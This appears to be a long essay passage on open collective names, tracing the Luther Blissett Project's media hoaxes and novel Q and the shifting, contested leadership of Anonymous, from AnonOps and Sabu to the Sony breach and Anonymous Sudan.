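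In Bologna the hoaxers targeted one journalist, who specialised in satanic scares. They filled a schoolbag with black candles, a skull and two human shinbones, left it in a luggage locker at the railway station and posted him the receipt. Wu Ming 2 told Jenkins that the journalist was on holiday for three weeks. By the time he found the bag and put it on the front page, a local magazine had printed Blissett's confession, which predicted that he would do so. According to Wu Ming 2, the journalist never wrote about the Children of Satan again, and the city's other two dailies began to question the case.

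The founders called this *media homeopathy* because a small dose of lies was supposed to cure a larger one. The cure depended on people hearing the confession and believing it. Introvigne (2023), a sociologist of religion, draws a gloomier lesson from a later book by Wu Ming 1 himself and names it the "Law of Wu Ming": never invent a conspiracy as a joke, because some people will believe it and you won't be able to stop them. The Viterbo hoaxers at least had a confession ready and a video that made the hoax hard to believe, but they could not reach everyone who had been frightened for a year.

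### The Mondadori book

On 8 March 1996 Mondadori, one of Italy's largest publishers, brought out *net.gener@tion*, a book credited to Giuseppe Genna and Luther Blissett. There are two accounts of how this happened.

L'Unità carried Genna's version on the day of publication. By his account, he had collected discussions by various Luther Blissetts he came across on the internet, added some of his own thoughts, and put his name and copyright on the result. Mondadori printed an odd note in the book dissociating itself from the contents. The newspaper treated the affair as a theft whose victims could hardly complain, because they rejected copyright and so could not claim any rights. Nor could they accuse Genna of inconsistency, since everyone was Luther Blissett. A Bologna group remarked that if the book had been any good, they would have told people to photocopy it.

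Within days, a Luther Blissett presented the affair as a hoax, writing to *Corriere della Sera* that he had sent Mondadori "scraps of the countercultural debate from two or three years ago", including passages that were plainly false. This became the accepted version. Scateni (2000), in *Gli «altri» Luther Blisset*, lists the book among Blissett's pranks and adds that it disappeared from the shops a few days after the revelation.

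Both accounts may be true, since the people who sent the scraps need not have told the people who complained. Someone may also have realized that the book would be embarrassing and falsely claimed to have planned it. An open name makes that easy, because nobody can say what Luther Blissett intended. The *Corriere* article warned readers that the claim of a prank might itself be a prank. Whether or not it was a prank, Mondadori had claimed copyright on the work of an author famous for refusing it, and had given the text so little attention that the hoax was believable.

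Blissett also hoaxed smaller publishers. In April 1996 Castelvecchi, which had published Blissett's *Mind Invaders* a few months earlier, brought out a collection attributed to the American anarchist Hakim Bey, with Fabrizio P. Belletati credited as translator. Left-wing papers praised it and it sold out. Blissett (1996) then announced that he had written the whole book and that Belletati didn't exist.

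### *Q* and its four authors

Belletati reappeared three years later as a novelist. *Q*, published by Einaudi in March 1999 under the name Luther Blissett, is a 650-page story of spies, heretics and peasant revolts in the Reformation. It was by far the most successful work under the name, selling 30,000 copies by September and reaching the final of the Strega, Italy's best-known literary prize. Many people guessed that Umberto Eco had written it, but he denied it. The Independent's *A Week in Books* describes the novel as an allegory of the Italian left since the 1970s.

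The real authors came forward almost at once. *The name of the footballer cited in literary mystery* (Owen, 1999) lists the names printed in *La Repubblica*: Federico Guglielmi, Luca Di Meo, Giovanni Cattabriga and Fabrizio Belletati. The first three names were real. The fourth was a small hoax by Bui, who had used the name of the nonexistent translator. The publisher said that anyone could reprint the book.

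Ashley Benigno, writing for the German online magazine *Heise* that September, called what the authors had done "an act of cold-blooded murder". Benigno argued that multiple names existed so that people could do without personal recognition and financial reward, whereas these four had a bestseller and their names in the paper.

Bui replied that a multiple name is a tool, and you can't betray a tool. The rest of the Project had known about the novel during the three years it took to write, and only one person had complained, for personal reasons. More people had adopted the name since publication, including newcomers in southern Italy who were stealing figures of the baby Jesus from churches and demanding ransoms for the poor. The four writers refused to appear on television, and the only photograph in circulation showed them from too far away to be recognised.

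The last point is the strongest, because Kantor performed as Monty Cantsin in person for decades. Readers of *Q* knew who had written it but not what they looked like. The four writers also never claimed to be Luther Blissett in any special sense. Faena's *Luther Blissett and the Disappearance of the Author* reports that they called themselves 0.04% of the Project, which would imply 10,000 members. The figure was surely a joke that played down their own importance.

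Benigno was still right about the effect on outsiders. By February 2000 Scateni was calling the people who wrote *Q* the most famous "nucleus" of Luther Blissett and crediting them with many earlier books and hoaxes. Journalists could now ask four people in Bologna about Luther Blissett, and they kept doing so.

### The footballer's view

The publicity around *Q* also sent reporters to the real Luther Blissett, a footballer who had scored five goals in 30 games for AC Milan. That record earned him the nickname "Luther Missit" and gave rise to a cruel story that the club had bought the wrong black player from Watford. The activists told Owen that they had picked him because he was a nice man who had become the target of racist jokes, and that the Project was a way of taking revenge on stupidity. Bui reposted Owen's article but complained that it included things they had never said. Another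 former member has said they chose the name because it sounded funny.

Blissett himself told the paper, "I am not pleased, but what can you do about it?" He was in the same position as the founders with *Capital*, except that they had chosen to get involved. The Independent's columnist suggested that the authors would have been braver to call themselves Silvio Berlusconi, and that they might send a large donation to a benefit match Blissett was organising for Watford.

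The footballer Luther Blissett later accepted the use of his name, or at least learned to enjoy it. On a British television show in 2004, he took out one of the Italian books published under the name and read aloud, in Italian, that anyone can be Luther Blissett simply by adopting the name. The hosts and guests ended the programme by declaring in unison that they were Luther Blissett.

### The seppuku

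On 31 December 1999 many of the Project's veterans gave up the name. They called this a *seppuku*, after samurai ritual suicide, and described it as the end of a five-year plan. Bui insisted that it had nothing to do with *Q*, since they had announced it to the press more than two years earlier. The March 1997 interview he cites is less definite. In it one Luther Blissett says that he "might as well die and become something else" at the end of 1999, and adds, "Who knows?"

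The reasons Bui gave for leaving concern the founders' hold over the name more than the planned end date. He complained that newer adopters tended to adore the "first wave movers", which made the founders look like a central committee. In the farewell essay he added that if he kept answering questions he would become a "Blissettologist", or the Project's André Breton, after the writer who presided over Surrealism and expelled people from it. Stewart Home had stopped using the name Karen Eliot for much the same reason, but a whole group left Luther Blissett at once, on a date they had announced in advance.

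Their announcement suggested seppuku to people who had used the name for five years or more, and said that nobody else had to follow. Bui explained that they chose the word because in seppuku, unlike plain disembowelment, a second person beheads the dying man, and anyone who took up the name later would be doing the founders this service. He also recommended *The Mask of Zorro*, in which an ageing Zorro trains a younger man to wear the mask, although Zorro, unlike the founders, chooses his successor.

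The name Luther Blissett was in use again within six weeks. On 6 February 2000, in *The Great Art Swindle*, 0100101110101101.ORG and Blissett (2000) confessed to inventing Darko Maver, a Serbian artist known for leaving mannequins made up as murder victims in hotel rooms and empty houses. Maver had supposedly died in prison in April 1999, and his work had been presented at the Venice Biennale that September. Members of the press sometimes knowingly helped with Blissett's hoaxes. Antonio Caronia, a critic whose article appears alongside Scateni's, admitted that he had written about Maver in a magazine while knowing that he did not exist, and thought the hoax would be useful once its makers owned up to it.

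In 2015 a false announcement spread that Ryanair would fly refugees without visas to northern Europe and pay the fines that airlines face for carrying them. *Luther Blissett è vivo* (Ciccarelli, 2016) reports that newspapers and television picked up the story and Ryanair's share price jumped. The company denied the story, and Luther Blissett claimed responsibility.

The Ryanair hoaxers told a plausible story and then promptly confessed, as the Project had done with *Chi l'ha visto?*. The Kipper and Viterbo hoaxes were meant to make people ashamed of what they had believed, but the Ryanair hoaxers wanted people to notice, for a few hours, that refugees drown at sea because of rules about who may board a plane, and that someone could change those rules.

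### How many Luther Blissetts were there?

The founders have always said that the hoaxes were secondary. Wu Ming 1 told Jenkins that myths are "stories that keep communities alive and together", and that the Project mainly aimed to create a community around Blissett's myth, using pranks to spread it. He compared this to fan fiction, in which readers extend the lives of characters they love, and said that people coordinated without needing to know one another, as if by messages in bottles.

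The evidence here suggests that a few dozen closely connected people did most of what Luther Blissett is remembered for. For the Kipper hoax, people in Bologna, Friuli and London had to tell a television crew the same story about an imaginary cyclist, and Blissett says that he consulted all of them before agreeing to the filming. Two people made the portrait, four wrote *Q*, and Bui edited the newsletter for its whole run. The same names also recur abroad. *Luther Blissett in Germany* attributes a Blissett text in a Berlin magazine to Stewart Home, who had also played Kipper's worried friend in London.

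The surviving record may overstate the founders' share of what Luther Blissett did. Hoaxes that take months and fool national television need organisers and get into the newspapers, but someone who signed one letter to a local paper in 1996 probably left no trace. Much of the record also comes from the Project's archive and the founders' interviews, which naturally contain more about the founders. The founders clearly did not direct some acts, such as *Capital*'s book reviews, which embarrassed Bui. The Roman group ran its own show and street actions, and Blissett says that without it the name would have remained a monopoly of northern Italy.

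The founders' account describes how the name spread better than it describes how the work got done. A small network made Luther Blissett worth imitating, and other people then imitated him in ways the network couldn't predict and sometimes disliked. The founders had influence because they played him better than most people did and because they had the mailing list.

It is hard to tell from later uses of the name how much it depended on the veterans. The Luther Blissett who explained the Ryanair hoax said that it celebrated "our" twentieth anniversary. This may have been a veteran who had ignored the seppuku, or a newcomer, perhaps still at primary school at the time of the Kipper hoax, who said "our" because they were speaking as Luther Blissett.

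## Who steered Anonymous, if anyone could join?

Small groups steered parts of Anonymous for a few months at a time, usually because they ran the chat server where people had gathered or had technical skills others lacked. None of them controlled the name. Luther Blissett's founders chose the persona for a purpose and showed other people how to play it, but the first people to post as Anonymous hadn't picked the name, since 4chan attached it to their posts.

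### From pranks to street protests

Before 2008, people used the name Anonymous almost entirely for trolling, which at its worst meant publicly humiliating strangers for "the lulz", or laughs. *Anonymous in Context* (Coleman, 2013) recounts that Fox News called Anonymous the "Internet hate machine" in 2007 and that participants gleefully adopted the label.

In January 2008 critics of the Church of Scientology leaked a recruitment video in which the actor Tom Cruise praised the church's work. The church threatened to sue websites that refused to take the video down, and people on 4chan retaliated in their usual way. They ordered unpaid pizzas and escorts to Scientology churches, faxed them pictures of nude body parts and made prank calls to a church hotline. They also jammed church websites with a *distributed denial of service* (DDoS) attack, in which many computers overload a site with requests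 so that visitors can't reach it.

Someone then released a video calling for the "systematic dismantling" of the church. Its makers meant it as a joke, but it started an argument about whether to protest in earnest, and enough people wanted to try. On 10 February 2008, by Coleman's count, more than 7,000 people demonstrated in 127 cities. Many wore plastic Guy Fawkes masks to hide their faces, and the mask became the emblem of Anonymous.

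Many of the demonstrators knew little about Scientology. 4chan discouraged even regular nicknames, so its users rarely got to know one another, and many came to meet other users and didn't plan to protest again. Enough of them carried on to form Project Chanology, a campaign against the church that lasted at least five years. Trolls complained about the new seriousness, but neither side could stop the other, and people on 4chan were still raiding strangers as Anonymous in 2009.

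Nobody had the authority to decide that Anonymous should become political. Some people used the name for political activism, and Coleman thinks heavy press coverage helped keep that activism going. Presumably, some people who liked what they read joined in.

### The ban of September 2010

In September 2010 a group of Anons, as participants call themselves, was organising against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a proposed international treaty on copyright and counterfeit goods. They met on a server for Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-only system in which people talk in separate channels. Most wanted to use only legal methods, but a handful wanted what one participant described to Coleman as "a full on classic Anon assault", with faxes, phone calls and unwanted pizzas. The minority lost the argument and also lost access to the server.

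They kept the name Anonymous and launched DDoS attacks on copyright lobbies, including the Motion Picture Association of America, in defence of file sharing. They attracted a sizeable following and, after drifting between chat networks, set up their own server, AnonOps, in November. It became one of the biggest Anonymous networks and drew far more press attention than the campaigners who had thrown them out.

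A political party that expels a faction can tell newspapers that its members no longer speak for the party, and they have to find a new name. Here the majority could only stop the minority from talking in one place. The ban probably made the disagreement worse, since people who might have talked the minority out of an attack were no longer in contact with them. But it also slowed the minority down, because they needed about two months to find new collaborators. By early December their chat rooms had gone quiet again.

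Members of Project Chanology disapproved of AnonOps too. They had given up DDoS attacks after the first weeks of 2008 and tended to dismiss the networks that used them. Participants eventually summed up such quarrels with the slogan "Anonymous is not unanimous".

People with no connection to any Anonymous group also protested against ACTA, the treaty that caused the split. Early in 2012, members of a left-leaning Polish party held paper Guy Fawkes masks over their faces during a session of parliament.

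### Seventy people, then seven thousand

AnonOps's chat rooms became busy again because of a dispute it hadn't started. WikiLeaks was publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, and PayPal, MasterCard and Visa had stopped handling donations connected with it. AnonOps launched DDoS attacks on all three companies. Supporters began arriving in large numbers on 9 December 2010, and within a couple of days the number on its channels rose from 70 to 7,000, although some of these were automated accounts. One participant told Coleman that the organisers were "stunned and a little frightened".

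Most of the newcomers contributed less to the attacks than they thought. They could download a free program, Low Orbit Ion Cannon, which made their computers send requests to the target. But a few skilled participants carried out most of the attacks with *botnets*, large networks of other people's computers that they controlled without the owners' knowledge. Coleman doubts that the newcomers were technically necessary. The organisers did not always warn them that the program left their internet addresses visible, and prosecutors later charged some of the newcomers.

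This was fairly old-fashioned steering. The people with botnets could decide whether a site went down, and their press releases didn't mention the botnets, so the public saw a mass uprising. But they could not have produced the crowd by themselves. A few days earlier, the same organisers had used the same name and much the same tools, and hardly anyone had taken part.

### The channel called #command

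Bertram (2015), in *Authority and Hierarchy within Anonymous Internet Relay Chat Networks*, quotes a typical piece of propaganda: "Anonymous has no leaders, no gurus, no ideologists." The journalist Parmy Olson's book *We Are Anonymous* and a study by the sociologist Justus Uitermark contradict this. According to *Behind the Mask* (Jones, Nurse and Li, 2020), both describe a private channel, #command, where self-appointed leaders planned operations without other participants knowing. Coleman confirms that one of the biggest networks had a channel with this name, where people secretly chose targets and discussed hacks.

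Coleman (2017), in *Gopher, Translator, and Trickster*, thinks that Anonymous had no leader. From December 2010 she spent two years almost permanently logged in to nearly a dozen channels. In January 2015 an American television reporter called her, wanting to interview "the Julian Assange figure of Anonymous" that evening. She explained that there was no such person, partly because participants quickly ostracised anyone who tried to lead or become famous. But she also found close-knit teams, and an underworld she couldn't enter where people planned illegal acts. She thinks no one took over because there were several secretive groups, some of them at war with one another.

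The two sides mostly disagree about what "Anonymous" refers to. AnonOps had leaders in the winter of 2010–11, and the volunteers who didn't know about #command were misled. But the people in #command couldn't direct Chanology or the regional networks in Brazil and India, so Anonymous had no leaders if the name covers everyone who used it. Uitermark (2017) takes a middle position in *Complex contention*, arguing that dominant groups formed at various points, concentrated power and then lost it, although participants rejected hierarchy throughout.

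Coleman openly discusses a weakness in her evidence. She depended on the participants' goodwill, and in the first six months she chose her public statements carefully for fear of losing access. One core participant liked to tell her how easily he manipulated reporters, and she concluded that he was manipulating her too, by making her feel like an insider. A hidden leadership could have fooled her for a while. But she later checked many of the claims she had heard against leaked chat logs and court documents, and staging the public attacks between rival networks would have taken an elaborate effort.

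Participants tried to prevent individuals from becoming famous, which the Neoists around Monty Cantsin had failed to do. In *Reconsidering Anonymity in the Age of Narcissism*, Coleman reports seeing them gently warn newcomers who fished for praise and ridicule people who attached their legal names to something they had made. They banned a few offenders from chat channels. Coleman once helped word a video and was so pleased with the result that she found it hard not to take any credit.

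People who used the name Ned Ludd hid their identities because they could be hanged. Fear of the police can't fully explain why Anonymous participants did the same, because most of them did legal things, such as making videos or writing manifestos, that they could safely have signed. The rule against fame could be enforced in the channels because people who broke it wanted to stay there, but it was less effective outside them. For example, Sabu, a hacker who was secretly an FBI informer, became the public face of one group through a popular Twitter account under that nickname.

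That group, Operation Antisec, also shows how easy it was to leave Anonymous and come back. In spring 2011 some of the hackers around AnonOps started a separate crew, LulzSec. One said they were tired of getting thousands of private messages asking for help with random operations. LulzSec announced that it was neither Anonymous nor a splinter group of it. The crew disbanded in June, and many of its members regrouped as Antisec, which they loudly advertised as an Anonymous operation. Another small team, the Cabin Cr3w, had formed partly to make fun of Antisec, and it also used the Anonymous name.

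### Commanders or showmen?

Early in 2011 Aaron Barr, the head of the security firm HBGary, announced that he had identified Anonymous's leaders. According to Bertram, Barr pictured a conventional hierarchy in which fewer than thirty people made the decisions. A small group of hackers responded by breaking into the firm's servers and publishing some 70,000 of its emails. The attack at least showed that a few people could act quickly without consulting anyone else.

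Bertram tested for a hierarchy in 5,355 chat logs from January to October 2012. IRC marks a user's rank with a symbol in front of the nickname, and users with higher ranks can do more, such as remove others from a channel. In a sample of 1,104 logs, 96.1% contained at least one ranked user, and most of the rest came from short-lived or nearly silent channels.

This figure is weaker evidence against leaderlessness than it seems, because ranks are built into IRC software and almost any group that used it would have them. What the ranked users did is more informative. Bertram read the logs of two channels closely and found that ranked users behaved very differently in each.

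In the first, an environmental channel called Op Green Rights, ranked users did nearly all the talking. They proposed attacks, often on the agricultural company Monsanto, and the others frequently ignored them. The second, Op Australia, served participants in Australia and New Zealand, and as few as five people made its decisions. Its leader, nicknamed Juzzy, put two deputies in charge when he was away and ejected a user who delighted in repeatedly "slapping" him. Other users still regularly challenged his position.

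Bertram suggests that the difference comes from turnover. The same people kept coming back to Op Australia, so its leaders could build authority over them, while most visitors to Op Green Rights soon left. In a third channel, observed on four dates in October 2012, many of the ranked users reappeared but most of the others did not. Bertram therefore compares ranked users to circus showmen competing for the attention of a passing crowd. The explanation is tentative because only two channels were studied in detail. Cause and effect could also be partly reversed, since people may keep coming back to a channel because someone runs it well.

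The comparison fits AnonOps in December 2010, when the same organisers went from having few participants to having many within days. It also fits a call that Coleman received after protests in January 2012 helped to defeat an American copyright bill. A well-known venture capitalist who had helped to organise the protests wanted to know whether Anonymous could be harnessed more directly for internet reform. Participants have a stock answer to such requests: "We are not your personal army."

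### Counting Anonymous on Twitter

Jones and colleagues looked for leaders on Twitter. They started from five prominent Anonymous accounts, whose followers and friends (the accounts they followed) came to about two million. From these they picked out roughly 38,000 whose names contained a word such as "anon" or "legion", and examined them by hand. They counted an account as Anonymous only if it had such a word in both its name and its description, and also displayed a Guy Fawkes mask or the other common emblem, a headless businessman. This left 9,337 accounts.

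They used the hand-checked accounts to train a program to recognise Anonymous accounts using their profiles but not their tweets. They ran it on all the followers and friends of the original five, then on those of every account it had found. This produced a network of 20,506 accounts.

The researchers mapped who followed whom and scored every account on four standard measures of influence. The simplest counts an account's connections, two others give more weight to connections with well-connected accounts, and the fourth is higher for accounts that link otherwise distant parts of the network. On all four, a few accounts scored highly and the vast majority had practically no influence. On average, 91.5% of the 50 most influential accounts dated from 2013 or earlier.

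They also analysed the latest 1,500 tweets from each of the six highest-scoring accounts, using software to find words that tend to occur together. All six accounts discussed politics, especially American politics, and data issues. Five discussed leaks, with repeated mentions of WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden. The analysis found no sign of the lulz, and only one Anonymous operation, a set of attacks on banks in 2016, was prominent enough to appear in the results.

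The number of new accounts in the network peaked around 2012 and 2013 and then fell, although Twitter as a whole kept growing. Only 9% of the accounts tweeted in 2019. Jones and colleagues link this decline to the arrests of prominent participants between 2011 and 2013. They conclude that Anonymous was much less flat than its participants claimed.

The evidence for concentrated influence is weaker than it looks. Every account in the sample was connected to one of the five starting accounts, either directly or through one other account, so those five were bound to rank highly, and four of them were in the top six. If the sample had started from five Brazilian accounts, it might have shown a different elite. Attention is also unequal almost everywhere on social media. A map of gardeners on Twitter would probably also show a few accounts with many followers and thousands with almost none.

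More importantly, an account with many followers can publicise an operation, which matters when the operation needs a crowd, but it can't make anyone join. The top accounts were leaders only if other people did what they suggested, and the study didn't examine whether they did.

Nobody could control who used the name Anonymous, but only people with the password could post from its big accounts. In 2013 the largest of them, Your Anonymous News, had more than a million followers and about 25 contributors, according to Coleman. It was in effect a collective pseudonym inside an open name.

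The similar topics are harder to dismiss because, while any political account would have mentioned Donald Trump in those years, not all of them would have kept returning to WikiLeaks. Someone who wanted to know what Anonymous stood for would probably have found these accounts first and seen much the same concerns in each. The accounts may have kept the persona recognisable without directing anybody, as the founders of Luther Blissett did by playing him well.

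The study also lacks a baseline for the 9% figure. Many people open a Twitter account and abandon it, so some of the decline would have happened without any arrests.

### A changing crowd

The media researcher Davide Beraldo found a much less stable network when he followed everyone tweeting the hashtag #Anonymous between December 2012 and November 2015. Jones and colleagues report that, from one month to the next, roughly half of the accounts in his data dropped out and, on average, only 12.6% of the connections between accounts remained.

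The two methods capture different people. Jones and colleagues counted accounts that presented themselves as Anonymous, a label someone might adopt once and leave in place for years. A hashtag search also includes journalists, critics and people who used the tag once in passing, so we should expect high turnover. In *Unfolding #Anonymous on Twitter* (2022), a later article on the same three years, Beraldo himself warns that treating everything a hashtag collects as one thing involves simplifications. The two sets of results are still compatible, and suggest a small number of long-lasting accounts and a crowd that kept changing, which is also what Bertram saw in the chat rooms.

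People acting as Anonymous did not always agree about what they were doing. *Contentious Branding* (Beraldo, 2017) describes two tweets from a prominent Turkish Anonymous account on 27 February 2015. In one, the account asked followers to help with an operation against the Islamic State by reporting the group's accounts. In the other, it applauded an attack on an Israeli website, whose homepage now displayed a Guy Fawkes mask and the slogan "the Caliphate will transform the world". In an article by ILLC, a research institute at the University of Amsterdam, Beraldo says that what defines Anonymous is "not its content, but its packaging".

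Coleman had found more agreement than this. In 2013 she wrote that only a handful of actions under the name had been out of character, citing a lone hacker who opposed abortion and attacked Britain's largest abortion clinic. She was mostly observing the main chat networks in their busiest years, when people planning an operation had to persuade others in the same channels to join. Beraldo's material is later and comes from a much wider range of people, many of whom may never have visited those channels. The difference suggests that the channels did much to keep uses of the name consistent, even though nobody there could control it.

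### The revival of 2020

Anonymous suddenly seemed to be back after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a black man, on 25 May 2020. During the protests that followed, Your Anonymous News gained about 3.5 million followers. Jones, Nurse and Li repeated their earlier search in *Out of the Shadows* (2021) and found 33,820 Anonymous accounts. More than 10,000 of these dated from the first half of 2020, most of them from June.

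The protests clearly contributed to it. Between May and August, Black Lives Matter and the Floyd protests were the most common subjects in the network's English-language tweets. The researchers found no tweets that criticised the movement, even though people acting as Anonymous had attacked its websites in 2016. But by 19 June, less than four weeks after Floyd's death, the network was posting very few tweets on the subject.

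Many of the accounts may not have been run by people. Jones and colleagues tested accounts with Botometer, a tool that rates how automated an account's behaviour looks from 0 to 1, and more than half scored above 0.8. These high-scoring accounts tweeted less than the others, and the most common type the tool could identify was the fake follower, which exists to make other accounts look popular. Accounts from before 2020 scored much the same as the new ones, so the researchers concluded that automation had probably inflated their own earlier count as well.

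Botometer can't prove that a particular account is a bot, and the researchers wanted a tool designed for Anonymous accounts before anyone relied on the result. An account that a teenager set up during the protests and abandoned a week later might resemble a fake follower.

In the second study, the researchers also checked every account that their program had labelled Anonymous. About one in five had nothing to do with Anonymous, since "anon" appears in many unrelated names. They reported no such check in the 2020 study. If the program made mistakes at a similar rate then, three or four thousand of the 20,506 accounts didn't belong in the network.

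The second count ended in 2020, so it is a poor guide to who uses the name in 2026. Later adopters include a group that called itself Anonymous Sudan. Coleman noted in 2013 that trolling under the name had almost stopped but that nothing prevented its return. The earlier shift from prank calls to street protests had taken only a few weeks.

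## Can anyone be an impostor when everyone may use the name?

People can lie while using an open name, but they aren't impostors merely for using it. An impostor normally claims a position that belongs to someone else, or one that someone else has to grant, such as that of a licensed doctor. Nobody grants the name Anonymous, so a teenager, a police officer and a foreign spy are all free to sign with it.

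An open name rules out only the complaint that someone had no right to use it. Adopters still disown one another's acts, and "that wasn't Anonymous" can mean several things. It can mean that the act did not come from a particular chat network, website or account, which people with access to that channel can check. It can mean that whoever acted is lying about who they are, for instance by posing as a protester while working for a government. Outsiders can sometimes check that too, though it may take a police investigation. Or it can mean that the act goes against what the name stands for, which people can argue about indefinitely because no one has the authority to settle it.

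### The PlayStation breach

In early April 2011, people acting as Anonymous attacked Sony's websites and its PlayStation Network, the online service for its game consoles, because Sony was suing a hacker. Consumerist's *Hackers Halt Attacks On PlayStation Network* (2011) quotes a post from soon afterwards on their news blog, in which they conceded that the network was a bad target and suspended the attacks until they found a method that wouldn't hurt Sony's customers. Less than two weeks later, someone broke into the network and accessed the personal data of millions of those customers, and Sony had to shut the network down.

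The first denial covered only the chat network AnonOps. Under the heading "For once we didn't do it", quoted in CIO's *Anonymous* (2011), the people behind the network wrote that AnonOps was not involved, but that other Anons might have acted by themselves. They could at least ask around within their own network. International Business Times reported some support for them from an unnamed person, who said that a firm handling Sony's security had been watching the Anonymous chat rooms and found participants as baffled as anyone. The same person thought that the incident didn't look like an outside attack at all, which makes the account less reliable.

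In May, Sony told Congress that it had found a file named "Anonymous" on one of its servers, containing the words "We are Legion". *Sony partially blames online vigilante group Anonymous for data breach* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) describes the phrase as the group's tagline. The file proved very little, because anyone who could break into the server could also name a file, and a thief who wanted to mislead the police had as much reason to leave it as a proud Anon did.

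This time the denial went much further. A press release from "Anonymous Enterprises LLC in Bermuda", quoted by KUNC (2011), argued that "no one who is actually associated with our movement" would do something that provoked a massive response from law enforcement. But people using the name had already attacked Visa, MasterCard and PayPal and published a security firm's emails, so fear of the police had not stopped them before. The argument is also circular. If stealing card numbers shows that a person isn't really associated with Anonymous, the denial is true whoever broke in, so it doesn't help Sony identify the intruder.

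The writers added that Anonymous had never been known to steal credit card data. According to TechRadar's *Anonymous again denies PSN attack*, they said that although the group was decentralised, its "leadership" did not condone such theft. They put the word in quotation marks, perhaps because they saw the difficulty of claiming leaders for a decentralised group. The clean record did not last long. Coleman recounts that in December 2011 the Antisec hackers broke into Stratfor, an intelligence firm, and used its customers' credit cards to donate to charity.

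GamesRadar's *Anonymous fires back at Sony and media accusations* quotes another release, in which people writing as Anonymous said nearly the opposite. They compared the name to John Doe, a placeholder that anyone may use, and said that it had no membership. This is a fair description of an open name but a poor defence against the charge, because adopters can't consistently hold that Anonymous has no members and that its members would never steal.

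It is still unclear who broke in. In 2013, Coleman thought that people had wrongly blamed Anonymous, "as far as we know", and noted that nobody had faced charges over the breach. The *Government's Notice of Intent to Move* (2014), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, listed the PlayStation Network among the targets of the "co-conspirators" of Sabu, the Anonymous hacker who became an FBI informant. The prosecutors did not name the hackers responsible or offer evidence. They were asking a judge to be lenient with Sabu, and their list may rest largely on what he told them.

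If the prosecutors were right, the press release from Bermuda would be badly wrong, but the AnonOps statement could still be true because it allowed that other Anons might have acted alone. Readers have more reason to believe people who speak only for their own channel, because those people claim less.

### Sabu

Other participants could hardly have caught Sabu by checking whether he was genuine. FBI agents came to the home of Hector Monsegur, the man behind Sabu, on 7 June 2011. He immediately agreed to cooperate and was back online within hours. His quick return mattered because, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, his hacking crew LulzSec planned to destroy evidence and disband if a member was arrested or stayed out of contact for long. Operation Antisec began later that month, so Sabu was already an informant when he became its public face.

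The FBI had him ask his collaborators for logs of the hacks they said they had carried out. His requests would not have seemed strange, because anyone can boast and hackers had good reason to ask one another for proof. When police later searched the collaborators' computers, they found copies of the same logs, which tied each nickname to a person. Fox News revealed his role on 6 March 2012, the day after the FBI arrested Jeremy Hammond, one of Antisec's core hackers.

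Monsegur really was Sabu and had hacked as Anonymous. He had as much right to the name Anonymous as anyone else, as would an FBI agent who had never hacked anything. Monsegur deceived people about who he was working for. Nobody could have discovered this by checking his nickname, Twitter account or writing style, because all of them were authentic.

It is less clear which of Antisec's acts, if any, this deception discredits. Coleman concludes that government interests at least partly manipulated the group. But Hammond and others believed in what they were doing, and Sabu's public tirades against the police and security firms were just what people expected from Anonymous. Disowning everything Antisec did after June 2011 would mean rejecting the work of several people who had sincerely adopted the name, because they had trusted Sabu.

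People affiliated with Anonymous vilified Monsegur online after his exposure, and some tried to publish his home address, but they had no way to stop him from using the name.

### Anonymous Sudan

Anyone can honestly use the name "Anonymous", so the name "Anonymous Sudan" could be false only in its claim to be Sudanese. If Russian intelligence officers used it, they would be lying about their nationality.

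The group appeared in January 2023 and soon began attacking Swedish companies and the national broadcaster, supposedly because someone had burned a Koran outside the Turkish embassy in Stockholm. In February, Truesec, a Swedish security firm, identified it as a front for Russia. Robertson and Gallagher (2023), in *‘Hactivists’ who targeted Microsoft claim they’re working for Sudan*, found other experts who agreed. The attacks came at moments that suited Moscow, such as when Sweden was trying to join NATO. The group had teamed up with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking group, and backed the Kremlin when Wagner Group mercenaries mutinied. Its representative denied working for Russia but said the group's interests were aligned with Russia's.

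Some people treated the theory as settled. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hackers posing as Islamic activists target Sweden* calls the group "Russia-based" in its opening sentence, but adds that Truesec couldn't tell whether the hackers worked for the Russian government or merely supported it.

In October 2024 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, who had been in custody since March. The Justice Department accused them of running Anonymous Sudan and a tool that launched more than 35,000 denial-of-service attacks in about a year, according to its announcement, reprinted in Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024). An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit, quoted by Insurance Journal (2024), that the leaders were in Sudan but sometimes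 appeared to act together with Killnet. Investigators told The Washington Post, in a report republished by Stars and Stripes (2024), that they had found no evidence that officials in Russia or any other country were involved.

An indictment is only an accusation, but this one seems to rest on better evidence than the Russian theory did. A volunteer group of security specialists found a program on one of the key servers that contained a hacker nickname used by one of the brothers. The nickname led to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and to email accounts that the FBI got a warrant to search. Truesec had argued largely from what the group said and whom it helped. The Bermuda press release used the same kind of argument about Sony, inferring who must have been responsible from how a group is supposed to behave. This argument is weak in both cases because people with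 different identities can behave in the same way, so a Sudanese hacker might like Russia and a member of Anonymous might steal a credit card.

Even with two suspects in custody, people disagreed about their motives. The local US attorney, Martin Estrada, described a "Sudanese nationalist ideology". According to the FBI's complaint, as summarised by Krebs on Security (2024), the famous attacks effectively advertised a service that customers could rent for as little as $150 a day. CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the case, thinks the brothers mainly wanted attention.

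Anons who disliked Anonymous Sudan had good reasons to say that it had betrayed Anonymous. They had long told outsiders "We are not your personal army", but Anonymous Sudan worked for hire. In February 2024 it attacked a Los Angeles hospital, which had to send incoming emergency patients elsewhere for about eight hours. Coleman had written in 2013 that no operation under the name had been meant to endanger lives. Still, the group's members could have replied that they were defending Muslims against hostile governments and that nobody had appointed the older Anons to define the name.

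### The abortion-provider hack

In March 2012 a man acting alone broke into the website of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, Britain's largest abortion provider. He defaced it with an Anonymous emblem and took the personal details of thousands of people who had contacted the charity. He opposed abortion and used an open name to act on that belief, without pretending to speak for AnonOps or working secretly for anyone.

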